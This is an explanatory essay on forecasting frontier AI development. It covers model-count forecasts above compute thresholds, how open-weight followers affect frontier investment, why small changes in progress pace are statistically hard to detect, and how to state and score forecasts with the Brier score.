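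### How many frontier models will there be?

Forecasts of how many labs will compete at the frontier have a different problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would be trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. Its central estimate was 165.

The forecasters started with the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, then divided that share among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

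The number of models then depends on how much of the training compute the largest one uses. Kumar and Manning illustrate this with a year in which developers use 10³⁰ FLOP for training:

| | Largest model uses 5% | Largest model uses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest model (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Typical size within a factor of ten of it (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Number of models in that range | 56 | 5 |

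In general:

number of models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ 2.8 / share of the largest

The formula doesn't include total compute, so someone could predict the world's training compute perfectly and still be off by a factor of ten on how many models are close to the largest.

The largest model's share of each year's training compute has varied widely. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, but the largest model of 2022 used 15%, and the share for 2024 was about 10%. Kumar and Manning allowed for anything from 5% to 50%. They expected more companies to train at the largest scale and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Mistral has since fallen far behind. Their 90% ranges contained all 24 of the past counts they checked, but they had fitted their model to data from the same years, so this is weak evidence that their forecasts are reliable.

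Even a correct count of models above a compute threshold would not show how many are at the frontier, because a model can be at or near the frontier with less compute. GPT-5 set a new ECI record in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the 10²⁶ threshold the US government had proposed. Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of the record using less than half the compute set by the EU's threshold.

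### Why the effect of followers is hard to forecast

Labs that follow close behind a leading lab can both lower and raise its investment. They leave it less time to earn back its costs, but they also give it a reason to hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher estimates that shorter leads reduce frontier spending by 10% and that competition raises it by 8%. Each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the researcher can be at least 94% sure of the direction of each effect. The combined estimate is a 2% reduction with a standard error of 7 points, which leaves only a 61% chance that spending falls. Sernau and Grogan wrote mostly about lost profits, which made the overall effect look much clearer than it was.

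Past releases are weak evidence on whether a follower's model will lead cloud companies to cut spending. Only two, R1 and Kimi K3, were sudden and prominent enough to serve as tests, and cloud companies spent more after both. Even if such releases led to cuts half the time, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no cuts after two of them. It would take five in a row without a cut to bring that probability below 5%.

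Forecasts also change what people do. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes the pressure on leading labs to find new, valuable tasks as open-weight models get better at the old ones. A forecaster may correctly predict that open-weight models will match today's best coding agents and still be wrong about the leading labs' revenue, because those labs expected the competition and moved into accounting or law.

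Labs behind the frontier also adapt. Lambert reports that leading American labs pay huge sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model can practice on. Other labs buy them later at a steep discount. Forecasters who expect Chinese labs to fall behind once they lose access to American models' outputs may therefore be overlooking another way for them to keep up.

Governments also respond to forecasts. If the US government had restricted open-weight models after Kimi K3, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly asked, a warning about competition from those models might have helped prevent it. Kumar and Manning say their own forecast has a similar problem, because rules that apply above a compute threshold could discourage companies from releasing models that exceed it.

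A handful of people make many of the decisions that matter. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that in the six weeks after the first draft of its report, a major American lab returned to open weights and Washington debated and rejected a ban.

Chance decisions average out in a large group but not in a small one. If 1,000 companies each tossed a coin to decide whether to use open-weight models, the share that did would almost certainly be between 45% and 55%. If four labs each tossed a coin to decide whether to publish their best model, all four would make the same choice one time in eight.

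Finally, the measures change. Lambert says that benchmarks shift their focus to different tasks every 12 to 18 months, so a two-year forecast may be about tests that nobody uses by then. He also points to Google's Gemini 3, which had "incredible benchmarks" but hardly mattered as an agent. The tests in the Intelligence Index also change between versions, so it is hard to score Dborin's forecast on the index he used.

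### A 10% change in pace would be almost invisible

Followers could change the pace of the frontier without anyone being able to detect it. A 10% change in pace is only 1.4 ECI points a year, while Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points in one day.

The release of a single model, Fable 5.2, raised the measured average pace by 16%, which is more than the effect we would be looking for. The record rose from 137 in September 2024 to 169 the day before the release, an average gain of 14.8 points a year. A day later, the average was 17.1 points a year.

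Fitting trend lines to many releases reduces the noise, but only slowly. Suppose labs set seven records a year, and the scores scatter around the trend by about 3 points, roughly what Epoch AI's prediction interval implies. A researcher compares the trend before some event with the trend after it, and wants the change to be at least twice its standard error. If the pace changes by d points a year, the researcher needs about this much data:

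years before and years after = (11 / d)^(2/3)

| Change in pace | Points per year (d) | Data needed on each side of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 4 years |
| 25% | 3.5 | 2 years and 2 months |
| 50% | 7 | 1 year and 4 months |
| 100% | 14 | 10 months |

Detecting a 10% effect on the pace would take eight years of data in total, even if nothing else changed the pace during that time. It would probably take longer, because record scores are not independent of each other. Researchers could detect the 2024 acceleration because it was large, about 8 points a year. People who say that open-weight models have slightly sped up or slowed the frontier may be right, but we can't yet use the ECI to check.

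### Five likely steps can make an unlikely story

A forecast often sounds convincing because each step in it is likely. To predict that open-weight models will slow the frontier by taking the leaders' profits, someone has to believe five things. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being true and none affects the others:

| Step | Chance that every step so far is true |
|---|---|
| Labs keep publishing the weights of strong models | 70% |
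| Those models stay within a few months of the frontier | 49% |
| Customers switch, or the leaders cut prices to keep them | 34% |
| Investors and labs spend less on frontier training as a result | 24% |
| Lower spending makes capability grow more slowly | 17% |

The forecast is probably wrong even though every step is probably right. The chance that the whole forecast is right also depends heavily on the estimate for each step. It is 8% if each step is 60% likely and 33% if each is 80% likely.

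The steps affect each other. If customers switch in large numbers, investors are more likely to cut spending. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later one has an 85% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them happen is 37%. But some steps may make others less likely, because a lab that gets close to the frontier has more reason to keep its weights private.

Multiplying can also make a forecaster too skeptical, because there may be other routes to the same result. For example, followers might slow the frontier by competing for scarce chips. If that route also had a 17% chance and was independent of the first, the chance of at least one happening would be 31%.

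### Will an open-weight model lead in 2027?

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will top a major overall leaderboard for at least 91 days in 2027. The main reference is the Intelligence Index. The days don't have to be consecutive, and a day tied for first place counts as half a day.

FutureSearch gives a 35% to 45% chance that an open-weight model reaches first place at all, which none had ever done on these broad rankings. Its overall forecast of 13% implies that such a model would have about a one-in-three chance of staying on top long enough. Recent leaders on the ECI typically lasted about seven weeks, so a model would need roughly two leads of that length.

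The forecast dates from mid-2026, when the best open-weight model was about 9 points behind on the Intelligence Index. By September 1, Mozilla put the gap at 3 points. The smaller gap makes a brief lead more likely, but it is weaker evidence that an open-weight model could hold first place for 91 days while several closed labs release new models every few weeks. A leading lab could also settle the question by publishing the weights of its best model.

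### How to state a forecast that can be scored

FutureSearch's question is a good model because two people who disagree about open-weight models could still agree on who had won the bet. A forecast needs a few things to make that possible:

- It names the measure, its version and who publishes it. "Open models will catch up" could refer to the Intelligence Index, the ECI or a company's own experience.
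- It gives a date and explains how to count. The lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52, 64 or 93 days, depending on the date when the count ended.
- It gives a probability or a range. "May", "eventually" and "as soon as" can fit almost any outcome.
- It covers ties, revised scores and discontinued benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score rose from 166 to 169 after its release, enough to change the answer to a close question.
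- It includes a simple alternative for comparison, such as no change since last year. A forecast that can't beat this has added nothing.

Here is an example with made-up numbers: "On December 3, 2027, the best open-weight model on version 1 of the Progress Index will be 60 to 200 days behind the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. I give this an 80% chance. If Artificial Analysis no longer publishes the index, the forecast is void."

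To score such forecasts, researchers often use the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. FutureSearch's 13% will score 0.02 if no open-weight model leads for long enough in 2027, and 0.76 if one does. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 either way. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 13% chance should happen about 13 times in 100. A long list of scored forecasts is much stronger evidence.

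Claims about cause and effect, such as "open-weight models will slow the frontier", can't be scored directly because nobody can observe how fast the frontier would have moved without those models. Forecasters can instead say in advance what evidence they expect. For example, someone who thinks open-weight models are taking the leaders' profits could predict that at least one leading lab will cut the price of an existing model by 20% or more within eight weeks of the next major open-weight release. For a fair comparison, they should also say how often labs make such cuts in other eight-week periods.
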